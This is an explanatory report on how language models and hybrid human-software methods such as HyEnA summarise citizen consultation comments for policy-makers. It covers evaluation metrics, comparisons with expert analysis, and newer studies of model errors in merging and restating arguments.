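# Language models in human-in-the-loop summaries of public opinion for policy-makers

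## How citizen feedback becomes a summary for policy-makers

In a public consultation, a government describes a policy it is considering and invites anyone to comment within a set period. Some questions have boxes to tick, and software can count those answers. Others ask people to reply in their own words. The replies to one such question form an opinion corpus of hundreds or thousands of comments, which vary in length and often make several points. Ministers cannot read all of these comments for every decision, so they receive a summary that lists the points respondents made and gives some idea of how common each one was.

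Until recently, officials or hired consultants wrote these summaries by hand. Governments now also use large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can classify, condense and write text on instruction. Officials usually check the output before anyone relies on it, an arrangement called human-in-the-loop.

Lack of time is the main reason for using language models to summarize citizen feedback. In spring 2020, Dutch researchers had one month to design a public exercise on easing COVID-19 restrictions, collect the comments and advise the government. More than 25,000 people took part. *Opinion diversity through hybrid intelligence* (van der Meer, 2025) reports that the researchers, working by hand, got through less than 8% of the written feedback.

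### Scale and cost

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimates in *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* that the government runs around 500 consultations a year and spends £20 million analysing them, with a single analysis costing up to £100,000. In *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, DSIT puts the labour at about 75,000 days a year. Together, these figures imply an average of about 150 days and £40,000 per consultation.

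These numbers are rough. In 2019 a minister told Parliament that the government held no detailed central record of consultations across departments (Parallel Parliament, *Public Consultation*, 2019). An older listing, Civic Tech Field Guide's *Consult (GOV.UK)*, gives 700 to 800 consultations and £80 million.

The number of responses also varies widely around the average. Iain Mansfield of the think tank Policy Exchange wrote that a consultation on higher education or competition policy typically receives 200 to 400 replies. The consultation on same-sex marriage drew over 228,000. The Civic Tech Field Guide listing estimates that 30,000 responses occupy about 25 analysts for three months. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the department runs around 55 consultations a year and typically spends over half of a consultation's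 budget on turning free text into structured data.

### From one comment to a published report

In March 2026 DSIT opened a consultation on children's lives online. The first open question was what benefits children get from social media and from being online. A mother might answer that her autistic son made his only friends online, though she takes his phone away at ten every night.

Officials first have to decide what counts as a response. DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) reports 116,211 responses across seven routes, including 24,534 full questionnaires, 279 individual emails and 33,141 campaign emails with identical or nearly identical wording. DSIT kept the campaign emails separate. If it had pooled them with the questionnaires and individual emails, they would have made up 57% of the combined set.

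Next, analysts read a sample to learn what people are talking about. The Department for Transport recommends 100 to 200 responses, and some researchers keep reading until new comments raise no new points. Deciding when to stop is a judgement, and analysts who stop early are most likely to miss rare views. If one respondent in a hundred makes a point, a random sample of 100 comments has a 37% chance of missing it, and a sample of 200 has a 13% chance.

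The analysts draw up a list of themes, the topics and reasons that recur in the sample. (Researchers who study arguments instead draw up key arguments, short statements that each represent a group of comments making the same point.) To find the themes, the analysts attach brief descriptive codes to passages, then group the codes and debate the groupings. There is no good human benchmark for this step, theme generation. The Department for Transport found no study in which separate human teams had drawn up lists from the same comments and compared them. Omissions at this step also do the most lasting damage. If nobody lists support for disabled children as a theme, nobody can count it later, and the mother's main point ends up under "social connection" or "other".

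Merging means deciding that two differently worded arguments make the same point. People find this hard. When van der Meer and colleagues asked crowd workers whether pairs of arguments gave the same reasoning, their agreement was 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One reader's judgements can also be inconsistent, as when they match argument one with two, and two with three, but not one with three.

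DSIT's *Summary of evidence document* (2026) lists "Social connection, inclusion, and wellbeing" first among the published themes for the 2026 question. It has separate entries further down for connecting with peers and community and for support and connections for neurodivergent or disabled children, both raised by "very few". Merging the entry on neurodivergent or disabled children into the first theme would have erased a distinct reason. However, keeping near-duplicates apart splits the count and makes each point look rarer than it is.

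Each theme then needs a name and a sentence to describe it. One theme in the same list is named "Parental oversight and/or teacher oversight key", and its description states that benefits are greatest when use is safe and supervised. A reader would take this for qualified approval, but the description ends by stating that most of these respondents saw no benefit in children being on social media at all. A theme's name and description can therefore fit the topic and still misstate which side people were on.

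The next step is theme mapping, in which someone decides which themes on the agreed list each comment mentions. The mother's reply clearly belongs under support for disabled children. It is debatable whether taking a phone away at ten counts as a remark about parental oversight, and experienced people disagree on such points. DSIT's *Consult*, a public record of the department's own AI tool for this work, describes a test in which two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions. They agreed on the themes 62% of the time, which somewhat understates their agreement because partial matches received no credit. They also made clear mistakes in 29 of 1,200 responses, such as skipping one or putting a label in the wrong place. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports another comparison, in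 which two experienced groups agreed only 55% of the time.

Mapping errors distort the counts of small themes more than those of large ones. If a coder wrongly adds a theme to one comment in a hundred, the count hardly changes for a theme that half the respondents raised, but a theme that 2% raised appears to have been raised by 3%.

When government summaries describe percentages in words, the same words can stand for different percentages. DSIT's 2026 scale calls 6% to 10% "few" and 11% to 25% "a small number". An earlier government response on procurement law reverses the order, using "a few" for 10% to 30% and "a small number" for anything below 10%. A minister who reads both documents could easily rank the same level of support differently. Sanchez-Graells, in *What's in a consultation?*, criticises the procurement response for engaging little with specific arguments. Even the lowest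 band can include many people. "Very few" on the DSIT scale covers up to 5%, which can be a thousand people if 20,000 answer a question.

Last, an official writes the report and chooses what to put first, which comments to quote and what to leave out. How often a theme comes up is a poor guide to these choices. The Department for Transport holds that a more common theme is not necessarily more influential for a decision, and DSIT sometimes gave space to a single organisation because nobody else offered its perspective. ETHOS's *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), by the Harvard computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman, explains why this step is hard to check. Which points matter depends on what the reader needs the summary for. Readers can easily ignore an irrelevant sentence, but they can't tell from the summary what was left out, and the full text is too long to search.

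### The claim under test

In a chapter first published as a journal article in 2024, van der Meer and five co-authors argue that "a plurality of (human) perspectives is necessary to perform sensitive tasks". They count summarising arguments among those tasks because policy-makers may learn about the sentiment of a population from the result. They accept that language models perform well at drawing inferences from unfamiliar text, and that "LLMs might be adequate for specific subtasks". Within HyEnA, a hybrid method that divides the work between people and software, they used a language model to write one sentence for each group of arguments already merged.

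The argument depends on "plurality". The same chapter objects to leaving the list of arguments to a few human experts, because their biases would then replace the public's views. So even a very accurate model would not resolve the objection, since it might still amount to one reader. A defender of automation can reply that software can read the same comments many times. CAT, the Department for Transport's tool, does this by using several model runs as separate analysts. But repeated runs of related models may not differ in the way that people with different lives do.

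Three risks lie behind the claim, and they call for different evidence.

Interpreting comments is subjective. Two competent readers can disagree about what a comment means, or whether two comments mean the same thing, without either being wrong. If only one person or model interprets the comments, there is no record of where another reader could reasonably have disagreed.

A summary distorts sentiment when it changes the direction or relative weight of the opinions respondents expressed. This can happen even if every sentence in the summary is true, when it covers only a common complaint and omits a minority view (an opinion held by a small share of respondents).

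Out-of-distribution failure is a rise in errors when a comment's topic, viewpoint or language differs from the model's training text. Van der Meer reports that older automated methods handle known viewpoints well and new ones badly. The Department for Transport identifies slang and poor English as possible triggers, and DSIT identifies the acronyms and legal terms common in many consultations. Better models may well reduce this risk, but they help less with subjectivity, where there may be no right answer.

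### Who answers, and what a perfect summary would measure

Respondents to a consultation are not sampled but choose to take part, if they hear about it, care about the subject, have the time and feel able to write to a government. DSIT acknowledges that parents and children from poorer backgrounds were under-represented in its 2026 exercise. Organised groups also get their members to respond, and the volume of campaign emails reflects how many people a group can mobilise.

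The size of this effect is rarely measured, but DSIT paid the research company Savanta to measure it. Savanta asked the same questions of a nationally representative panel of 5,010 parents and of 39,116 parents who had chosen to respond to the consultation. In Savanta's *Children's Wellbeing Online*, 76% of the panel agreed that social media should have a minimum age of at least 16, compared with 91% of the self-selected parents. When asked to rank policies, 16% of the panel and 63% of the self-selected parents put a blanket ban first.

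Among young people, the difference ran the other way, with 29% of the panel aged 10 to 21 supporting a full ban for under-16s, compared with only 19% of the volunteers. Age does not explain the gap, because the volunteers were older on average and the older group in the panel was more supportive of a ban, at 40%. Reweighting the volunteers by age would therefore be unlikely to correct the figure, since they differed from the panel at least partly in their opinions.

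Question routing can narrow the group further. *Parental support for a social media minimum age of 16* (2026) released the data behind consultation figures that a minister had used in an interview. It reports that 96% of parents agreed with a minimum age of at least 16, but only parents who had already said yes to some minimum age saw that question. Among all 9,499 parents who answered the preceding question, the share is 85%, and these parents were still volunteers.

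Even a flawless summary of a consultation can only describe what the respondents wrote. It cannot measure the sentiment of a population, which is the use that van der Meer and colleagues had in mind. This changes which errors matter most. DSIT describes consultations as a way to draw out the range of insights on a policy, and on that view omitting an argument is usually worse than reporting its frequency as 12% instead of 15%.

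### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

Most tests of these tools compare a model's labels with a person's. Suppose a model assigns themes A and B to a comment, and a reviewer assigns A, B and C. Precision is the share of the model's labels that match the reviewer's, which is two out of two, or 1. Recall is the share of the reviewer's labels that the model found, which is two out of three, or 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum), which is 0.8 here. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure, so a high F1 requires both high precision and high recall. Theme generation can be scored the same way, by comparing the model's full list of themes with the list that people drew up.

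Raw agreement is simpler but gives much higher scores, because most themes are absent from most comments and every shared blank counts as a success. Suppose the agreed list has 20 themes. If the model and reviewer differ only on C and both leave 17 other themes blank, they agree on 19 of 20 decisions, or 95%. A model that never assigns any theme would still agree with the reviewer on those 17 blanks and score 85%, with a recall of zero.

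Kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce given how often each coder assigns labels, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the model labels 10% of the themes "yes" and the reviewer labels 15% "yes". Chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.85, or 0.78, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.78) / 0.22, about 0.77. For the useless model, chance agreement and observed agreement are both 0.85, so kappa is zero.

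In one of its tests, the Department for Transport found 93% raw agreement between its tool and human coders, but a kappa of only 0.71. That kappa counts as "substantial" agreement on one published scale and "moderate" on a stricter one. A known flaw of kappa is that it can fall sharply when one answer is far more common than the other, so the department reports both numbers.

Precision, recall and F1 treat the reviewer's labels as correct, while kappa measures agreement between two coders without treating either as correct, which suits a task where trained people often disagree. An average score can also hide the loss of a minority view. If a model misses a theme in all of the 1% of comments that mention it, its F1, averaged over all comments, falls by at most 0.01.

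## A controlled comparison of hybrid, automatic and expert analysis

*A Hybrid Intelligence Method for Argument Mining* (van der Meer, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of a hybrid method on citizen comments. It compares a list of key arguments that crowd workers and software drew up using HyEnA (Hybrid Extraction of Arguments) with the output of an automatic method, ArgKP, and with lists that six experts drew up by hand from the same exercise.

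The comments come from the Dutch COVID-19 exercise of spring 2020, in which participants chose their preferred combination from a set of policy options and explained in writing why they had picked some and not others. The researchers used comments by 26,293 people on three options: letting young people meet in small groups (13,400 comments), lifting all restrictions for people who were immune (10,567), and reopening hospitality and entertainment (12,814). They chose these three because opinion divided differently on each, with two-thirds of comments in favour of letting young people meet, 55% for reopening, and 17% for lifting restrictions on immune people. The comments on each option formed a separate opinion corpus. Software translated the comments from Dutch into English so that people from many countries could work on them.

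### Phase 1: extracting arguments from unlike comments

An annotator can't read 13,000 comments in an hour, and a random sample would repeat the same few popular points. HyEnA therefore uses farthest-first sampling, which chooses comments unlike those the annotator has already read. A small language model turns every comment into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that comments with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The software chooses the first comment at random. For each later one, it finds the five comments whose embeddings are farthest from those of everything the annotator has read or written so far, and a second program picks the clearest of the five.

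Five annotators per option each went through 51 comments in this way, for a total of 765. They first decided whether a comment contained an argument. If it did, and the point was not yet on their list, they wrote it down as a statement that could stand alone and marked it as for or against the option. For example, one annotator turned a parent's comment that their daughter missed her friends into "Positive for the psychological health of children". Some annotators copied a comment word for word, but most paraphrased.

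Annotators collected about 15 arguments each on average. They skipped just over half of the comments, mostly because these contained no clear argument, and marked roughly a fifth as repeating a point they already had. That share is low for corpora in which thousands of people make similar points, so the sampling seems to have worked.

Because HyEnA deliberately samples unusual comments, its list of arguments does not show how common each one is. A government that wanted to know how many citizens made each argument would still have to carry out theme mapping on the full corpus.

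### Phase 2: deciding which arguments match

Because the annotators worked alone, their lists overlapped. The combined lists held 91, 66 and 69 arguments for the three options. Sixty-nine arguments form 2,346 possible pairs, and the three lists together form about 8,600. A new group of annotators looked at one pair at a time and judged whether both arguments gave the same reasoning. The majority decided. (The article's text has seven people judging each pair, but its table of tasks has three, as does the project's supplementary material.)

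To save work, HyEnA sends only some of the pairs to people. Software first gives every pair two similarity scores. One uses embeddings to compare the wording of the two arguments. The other compares the topics that other annotators had assigned to each argument from a short list, and it is high when the topics are nearly the same. One pair ranks above another if it is at least as high on both scores and higher on one. This ranking is a partial order, because if one pair has closer wording and another has closer topics, neither ranks above the other.

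The software then strings ranked pairs together into paths that run from least to most similar. Suppose that one path has seven pairs with these invented scores:

| Pair | Wording score | Topic score | Label | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.25 | no match | software, after B |
| B | 0.31 | 0.33 | no match | people, second question |
| C | 0.38 | 0.33 | no match | people, third question |
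| D | 0.52 | 0.50 | match | people, first question |
| E | 0.60 | 0.50 | match | software, after D |
| F | 0.71 | 1.00 | match | software, after D |
| G | 0.85 | 1.00 | match | software, after D |

People start with D, the middle pair, and decide that its two arguments match. Pairs E, F and G are at least as similar on both scores, so the software labels them as matches too. People then judge B, the middle of the three remaining pairs, and decide that it is not a match, so A is not a match either. Finally, they judge C. Three human judgements have labelled seven pairs. The saving grows with the length of the path because each judgement labels about half of the remaining pairs. A path of 100 pairs would need at most seven judgements.

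In the experiment, people judged 3,302 pairs and the software labelled the rest, which cut the human judging by about 60%. This shortcut relies on the similarity scores ranking the pairs correctly. If annotators misjudge one pair, the software can also copy their error to other pairs that nobody reads.

Even when pairs of arguments are labelled correctly, the matches may not form consistent groups. "Young people can study together again" could match "Young people can see each other again" because both involve being together, and the second could match "Young people will be less lonely" because both involve the benefits of company. Yet studying and loneliness are different reasons, so similarity is not transitive. HyEnA's labels scored only 0.34 to 0.42 for transitivity, where 1 means that two arguments matching the same third argument always match each other. Inconsistent annotators and wrong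 automatic labels probably lowered the score further.

HyEnA treats each argument as a point and draws a line between every two that match. A clustering algorithm then looks for groups of points with many lines among them. The researchers adjusted the algorithm until the groups contained as few non-matching pairs as possible. They counted an argument left on its own as the maximum error, since otherwise the algorithm could score perfectly by grouping nothing. This rule puts minority views at risk, because it favours placing an unusual argument in a group where it may not belong.

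The algorithm produced 20, 14 and 18 clusters for the three options, and in the third phase a language model wrote one sentence for each. The supplement to *HyEnA* (van der Meer, Liscio and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, prints the clusters in full. Many are coherent, such as one containing seven statements that young people are at little risk from the virus or spread it less. Others are mixed. One combines claims that easing encourages spread and that the Netherlands has enough resources to get by for a long time. Another, marked as favouring freedom for immune people, includes "could lead to a second peak in cases", so no single sentence, whether written by a person or a model, could represent it fairly.

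### The comparison with ArgKP

ArgKP, a method from 2020, runs without people once set up. A filter picks out short, well-formed comments (about one in ten in this experiment) as candidate key arguments. A classifier trained on labelled debate arguments then scores how well each comment matches each candidate, and the comment goes to its best match if the score is high enough. This took about 12 million comparisons on the largest set of comments. ArgKP produced around 30 key arguments per option, compared with about 17 for HyEnA.

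Van der Meer and his co-authors took comments that both methods had assigned to an argument and asked new annotators whether the argument fitted. Precision, the share of assignments that a majority accepted, was about 0.80 for HyEnA and 0.56 for ArgKP, the automatic method.

HyEnA's own score shows how subjective the task is. In a further check, new annotators compared comments with the phase 1 arguments, which people had written straight after reading each comment. Precision was 0.79, and 0.77 for the full method, which includes the third phase. So about one time in five, most annotators did not accept a person's paraphrase of a comment. An automatic method that scored 0.80 on this test would do about as well as people.

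Coverage is the share of comments that a method links to at least one argument. The two methods had fairly similar coverage of all the comments each had processed. ArgKP had higher coverage on the option about immune people because the comments were repetitive, with 83% opposing the option and many making the same objections.

A method can cover most of a repetitive corpus and still miss most of the distinct reasons people gave. In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 comments, 600 call a plan unfair and the other 400 each make a rarer point. A method that recognises only the unfairness argument covers 60% of the corpus. In a sample of 100 comments chosen to be unlike each other, perhaps five are about unfairness, so the same method covers only 5%, even though it recognises the same single argument in both cases.

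The researchers also compared both methods on the same set of diverse comments, which HyEnA's annotators had read. Average coverage was 0.34 for HyEnA and 0.16 for ArgKP. Neither method could achieve coverage near 1 because about half of these comments contained no clear argument.

The design of this comparison favours HyEnA. A comment counted as covered by HyEnA if an annotator had extracted an argument from it, so the figure of 0.34 mostly reflects how often annotators found an argument to write down. It is not evidence that HyEnA's final list would cover comments that its annotators never read. The drop in ArgKP's coverage, by about half between the full corpora and the diverse sample, is more informative. It fits the worry that automatic methods do well on popular arguments and badly on rare ones, though part of the drop may be because farthest-first sampling also picks out odd comments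 that match nothing.

### The comparison with six experts

The experts had worked through the answers of 2,237 participants and listed the arguments for and against each option. The researchers estimate that this meant reading about 3,000 comments, roughly four times as many as HyEnA's annotators read. The lists overlapped as follows:

| Option | On both lists | Only on HyEnA's list | Only on the experts' list |
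|---|---|---|---|
| Young people may meet | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| No restrictions for the immune | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Reopen hospitality | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 10 | 5 |

The two lists shared 25 arguments, out of 30 in the experts' list and 35 in HyEnA's. For example, the experts' list omitted the physical well-being of young people, and HyEnA's list on reopening omitted the argument about building herd immunity. Van der Meer suggests that the experts' larger random sample happened to include no comments about physical well-being, and that reading more comments would have supplied the arguments missing from HyEnA's list.

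The results varied across the options. Seven of the ten arguments that HyEnA found and the experts missed concern young people. The experts did better on reopening hospitality, finding four arguments that HyEnA missed and missing only one that it found. The comparison covers only three options on a single topic, so it can't establish which pattern is typical.

Both lists may also be missing some of the same arguments. If the two methods had missed arguments independently, the overlap between the lists would imply that both missed about two more. The true number is probably higher, because an argument that very few people made is hard to find with either method.

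The table only counts arguments, so one that a single person mentioned in passing has the same weight as a central objection. The researchers could not calculate precision or coverage for the manual analysis because the experts did not record which comments lay behind each argument. Comparing the lists also requires judging whether an expert's argument and a HyEnA argument are the same, and the study's annotators often disagreed on judgements of this kind.

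Reading fewer comments did not necessarily save time. The working times in the supplement by van der Meer and colleagues add up to roughly 100 hours of human work. The 15 annotators spent about 10 hours in total extracting arguments, and tagging topics took about as long. Another 243 people spent around 20 minutes each judging pairs, or close to 80 hours in total.

In phase 1, annotators spent about 46 seconds on each comment. At that pace, the experts' 3,000 comments would take about 40 hours to read. The experts also had to merge and word their points, and the study doesn't report their hours, so it is unclear whether they or the crowd workers needed more time. But crowd workers were cheap, at £7.50 an hour, and hundreds of them can work at once, which matters to a government that needs advice within a month.

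Larger projects would make the balance worse, because doubling the number of arguments roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The researchers recognise that merging takes the most human effort, and suggest letting software form rough groups first so that people compare arguments only within each group.

### How stable are the human judgements?

Pairs of annotators agreed on whether two arguments matched about 67% of the time. This is a low score of 0.34 on a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50%. Agreement was 0.36 on whether an argument fitted a comment, the judgement used to calculate the precision scores, and much higher, at 0.81, on which topics to tag arguments with.

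In the 2022 supplement, van der Meer and colleagues argue that low agreement reflects the complexity of interpreting arguments, not a failing of HyEnA, and is a reason to combine many people's judgements. That is a fair point against trusting any single reader, human or machine, but low agreement also makes the output less repeatable. If all pairs were equally hard, a second group of three annotators would reach the same majority verdict as the first about 80% of the time. The remaining labels would change, and the software would spread those changes along the paths. The study does not report running phase 2 twice with different people, which would have shown how much the final list depends on who takes part.

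Majority voting can also discard perspectives that the method is meant to preserve. If two annotators think a pair of arguments makes the same point and the third sees a real difference, the pair counts as a match and the third reading is lost from the result. The individual votes could show policy-makers where annotators disagreed, but HyEnA's list of key arguments does not include those votes.

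The annotators also differed from the people whose opinions they interpreted. The 378 workers recruited through Prolific had an average age of 29, and about three-quarters were not native English speakers. They read machine translations of comments about Dutch rules, regions and nursing homes, and the 15 annotators in phase 1 reported an unclear translation in two to seven of every 51 comments. HyEnA used more readers than the expert analysis, but they were not a cross-section of the Dutch public. Van der Meer and colleagues say further work is needed to establish how annotators' backgrounds affect their reading.

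Long comments caused the most disagreement about whether an argument fitted, possibly because they contain several arguments. Such comments may be common in real discussions. Gurjar, Goyal and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *ArgCMV*, report that most of the arguments in their collection belong under several key points. The HyEnA study used a version of ArgKP with at most one key argument per comment, so some apparent errors on this test may come from comments that make more than one argument.

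### Four criteria for dividing the work

The researchers give four criteria for deciding which tasks should go to people and which to software:

1. People should read other people's opinions, because this encourages them to take another perspective.
2. People should do the tasks on which software may make considerable errors.
3. Software should do routine tasks.
4. Designers should choose between methods for a task by measuring performance on that task.

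The first criterion would still apply if software made no mistakes. Several annotators told the researchers that reading the comments had made them more sympathetic to the concerns in them. But these annotators were crowd workers with no part in the decision. The criterion would matter more if officials or other citizens did the reading.

The second criterion justified giving the merging to people in 2022, based on what software could do then, so it has to be checked again whenever models improve. The fourth criterion provides a way to check, but the researchers applied it mainly to the third phase, where they compared several ways of choosing a sentence for each cluster. They did not test a version in which software did the merging and people did the rest.

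HyEnA differed from ArgKP in how it selected comments, who extracted the arguments, who merged them and who wrote the final sentences, which limits what the comparison can prove. Its advantage could come from human understanding, or largely from farthest-first sampling, which is automated. Giving the same diverse comments to a language model, or random comments to the annotators, would have separated the two explanations. The researchers acknowledge that the effect of individual components remains unclear.

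### What newer models change

The article acknowledges that current language models would probably do better than ArgKP. No published study seems to have repeated the three-way comparison with a model from 2025 or 2026, but several have tested parts of it.

The study with the most similar data is a follow-up by van der Meer, Vossen and colleagues (2024), *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization*, which reused HyEnA's comments and key arguments. In summer 2023 they asked GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, to list arguments for and against the Dutch options, giving it the citizens' comments in one condition and only a description of the option in another. They then scored how similar in meaning its lists were to HyEnA's key arguments.

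The model did better without the comments. In van der Meer's thesis, the version without comments has a similarity score of 0.32, compared with 0.15 for the version with them. With the comments, the model tended to copy phrases, such as one that called the coronavirus an assassin. Without them, it wrote neutral, general reasons that sounded more like HyEnA's paraphrases.

This is a warning about the scoring as much as about the model. A list of arguments can score well on an automatic metric, and perhaps look right to a minister, even though no citizen's comment went into it. Such a list is most likely to miss the arguments nobody would have guessed, and finding those is a large part of the reason for consulting the public. The same thesis reports that models can miss up to half of the arguments that few people make. Those results come from older models, so they identify a problem to test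 for but don't show how today's models perform.

Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* that automatic methods have improved on the baseline. They used the same kind of pipeline as ArgKP but had a language model write the key arguments. Their score gives two-thirds of its weight to covering a set of reference arguments and one-third to avoiding repetition. With the open model Qwen3-32B, the pipeline's score rose from 0.85 to 0.93 on a standard collection of debate arguments and from 0.77 to 0.90 on posts from an online debate forum. With Llama-3.3-70B, however, the score on the debate arguments fell from 0.85 to 0.81.

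HyEnA's lead of 0.80 to 0.56 is therefore over a method that newer software has overtaken. It is unknown how much of that lead would remain against the newer software, because the two studies use different measures and debate arguments are usually cleaner than comments from a consultation. The models' training data may also have included the test collections, as Altemeyer and colleagues point out.

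A more serious challenge to HyEnA's division of work concerns merging, the step it gives to people. Shi and Cocarascu (2026), in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, examined the human labels in ArgKP21, a widely used collection of debate arguments grouped under key points. They asked annotators which of the arguments grouped under each key point expressed it. Annotators accepted 68% of the groupings in the human labels and 86% of those by Qwen3-235B, a model with no special training for the task. They also judged 95% of the model's key points to be distinct from one another, compared with 53% of the human ones.

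The human labels may be poor because of how they were produced, so this result does not show that the model understands arguments better than people do. In ArgKP21, people wrote the key points without working from the arguments, and annotators then matched arguments to key points one pair at a time, whereas the model worked on the whole set at once. HyEnA's phase 2 also has people judge isolated pairs. People who could see all the arguments together might group them more coherently. The test was also small, with three topics and one annotator per topic in the main comparison.

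Shi and Cocarascu then built a new set of labels. The model first groups the arguments and writes a key point for each group. Annotators remove arguments that do not belong, then try to place any unassigned arguments under an existing key point. One of the researchers reviews those that still do not fit and adds a key point if several share a reason that the model missed. An isolated idea stays unassigned, so a summary based on these groups could still omit a point that only one person made.

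Anastasiou and De Liddo (2024), in *A Hybrid Human-AI Approach for Argument Map Creation From Transcripts*, also put the model first. They propose that a model draft a map of the arguments in a meeting and that people then approve, edit or move each argument. They describe how to test whether human correction improves the map, but do not report such a test. In a trial on a speech in the European Parliament, three models produced noticeably different maps, so the choice of model affects what the human editor starts with.

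In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) used a model to extract topics from 4,322 submissions to a written consultation on the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act. The model attached at least one exact quotation to each of 15,368 topic labels, so readers can check any label against its source. HyEnA similarly links comments to key arguments. Quotations make it easier to catch labels with no basis in the text, but they don't help readers find passages the model missed.

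In these newer designs, people correct a model's draft, whereas HyEnA's annotators wrote their own. Correcting is usually less work, and the model can process every comment, so there is no need to sample. People also start from the arguments the model identified. Annotators who compared Shi and Cocarascu's corrected labels with the original human labels preferred the corrected ones in all 15 cases. The comparison did not include the model's uncorrected draft, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the human corrections.

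## Component tests of rewriting and merging arguments

Researchers who compare whole methods, as in the HyEnA study, can't tell which step made the difference. A component test varies one step and keeps the rest of the procedure fixed. Several studies have run such tests, or close approximations, on merging arguments and on rewriting, which means restating a comment or a group of merged arguments as a single clear sentence.

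Errors in merging arguments are harder to find than errors in rewriting them. A reader can spot a bad rewrite by comparing it with the original comment. But when a model merges two different reasons into one sentence, both comments may still fit that sentence, so a reader who checks them one at a time will not notice the error.

### One sentence for each group of arguments

HyEnA's third phase began with 52 groups of arguments from the earlier phases, averaging about four arguments each. Van der Meer and colleagues gave a language model the arguments in a group, told it that the context was the COVID-19 pandemic, and asked for one short key argument summarising them. They tried ChatGPT and a small version of Llama, Meta's open model. The Llama model had not been trained to follow instructions, so they gave it a half-finished sentence to complete.

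The comparison methods each picked an existing argument from the group rather than writing a new one. One picked the argument whose embedding was closest on average to those of the others, another picked the argument that a quality-rating program scored highest, and a third picked at random.

The researchers first tested whether the methods could recognise the groups. They drew 1,000 sets of three arguments, two from the same group and one from a different group, and had each method pick the odd one out, except the quality program, which rates arguments one at a time. The centrality method was right 64% of the time, ChatGPT 52%, random choice 33% and Llama 31%. Llama mostly chose the argument in a particular position, regardless of its content.

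The centrality method had an advantage here because the same embeddings helped form the groups in phase 2. Its lead over ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence that embeddings distinguish arguments better. Some of ChatGPT's "errors" may also have been reasonable, since a few groups contained unrelated arguments.

The researchers then used BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, to compare each method's sentences with the citizens' original comments. On average, no method did considerably better than random choice. The researchers suggest that the groups were coherent enough for almost any member to represent the rest. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the error rates on the odd-one-out test. BERTScore may also be too coarse to distinguish a good choice from a careless one.

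The researchers chose ChatGPT because its lowest scores were higher than those of the methods that copied an existing argument. Its median score was also higher than Llama's. They cared more about avoiding misrepresentation than about finding perfect matches, which is a sensible priority for a summary that a minister will read.

Finally, people judged whether the key arguments fitted individual comments. The table compares ChatGPT's sentences with the annotators' own arguments from phase 1.

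| Option | Precision, annotators' arguments | Precision, ChatGPT's sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Young people may meet | 0.787 | 0.816 |
| No restrictions for the immune | 0.848 | 0.833 |
| Reopen hospitality | 0.739 | 0.641 |
| Overall | 0.789 | 0.765 |

The overall loss is small, but precision on reopening hospitality fell by almost ten points. Van der Meer and his co-authors explain that a sentence covering a whole group is more general than an argument taken from one comment, so readers may not recognise a specific point in it. People judged only 193 to 248 comment-argument pairs per option, so chance could account for part of the fall.

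The model may not have caused all of the remaining loss of precision. Each of the annotators' arguments came from a single comment, while each ChatGPT sentence represented a merged group, so the comparison measures the combined effect of merging and rewriting. Some groups mixed arguments for and against the option, although usually only a small fraction were on the other side. A person writing one sentence for each of the same groups might have lost as much precision, but the study did not test this.

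Many individual verdicts also changed, which the averages don't show. When people judged the same comments against the new sentences, their verdicts agreed with the earlier ones at a kappa of only 0.26. Annotators often disagree on this judgement even when the wording stays the same, so some verdicts would have changed anyway.

Both models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how a current model would perform. The more lasting result is that a general sentence can represent a group fairly and still omit its specific points.

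### Restating comments from the Grand Débat

*The GDN-CC Dataset* (Lequeu, Labat and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent test. It uses contributions to the Grand Débat National, the consultation France held in 2019 after the Yellow Vest protests. The contributions were answers to open questions, which asked whether people had anything to add about taxation, the environment, the organisation of the state or democracy. One answer could contain several unrelated demands, so the researchers split each answer into single-topic units. They also marked which parts of a unit were proposals, observations or justifications. A model then restated each unit as a text that made sense on its own.

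Five graduate students in political science split 1,231 contributions by hand and found 2,285 units. To restate each unit, they started with a draft from one of four models, picked at random, and corrected it where necessary. For most of the work, they could reject a draft and ask for another. For the last quarter of the contributions, they had to correct the first draft, however poor, so that the researchers could count the errors.

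Annotators corrected 26.7% of the drafts in that last stage. The researchers then examined 100 corrected drafts, 25 from each model, and sorted the errors into four types. In 72% of them the model had added analysis or a conclusion that the citizen had not expressed, even though its instructions told it to add nothing. Another 13% were awkwardly phrased, 12% misunderstood the text or left out something important, and 3% included unnecessary detail. Multiplying the share of drafts corrected by the share of corrections for added analysis gives a rough rate for each model:

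| Model | Drafts corrected | Corrections for added analysis | Implied share of all drafts with added analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.3% | 76% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.8% | 72% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.9% | 80% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 60% | 18% |

The model's additions usually sound reasonable, so they are easy to miss. One person wrote only that owners of cars with large engines should pay a tax. The model's version added that the purpose was to encourage people to choose less polluting vehicles. The writer may have had that in mind, or may have wanted richer people to pay more. If an analyst later merges comments by their reasons, this one will count as an environmental argument that its author never made.

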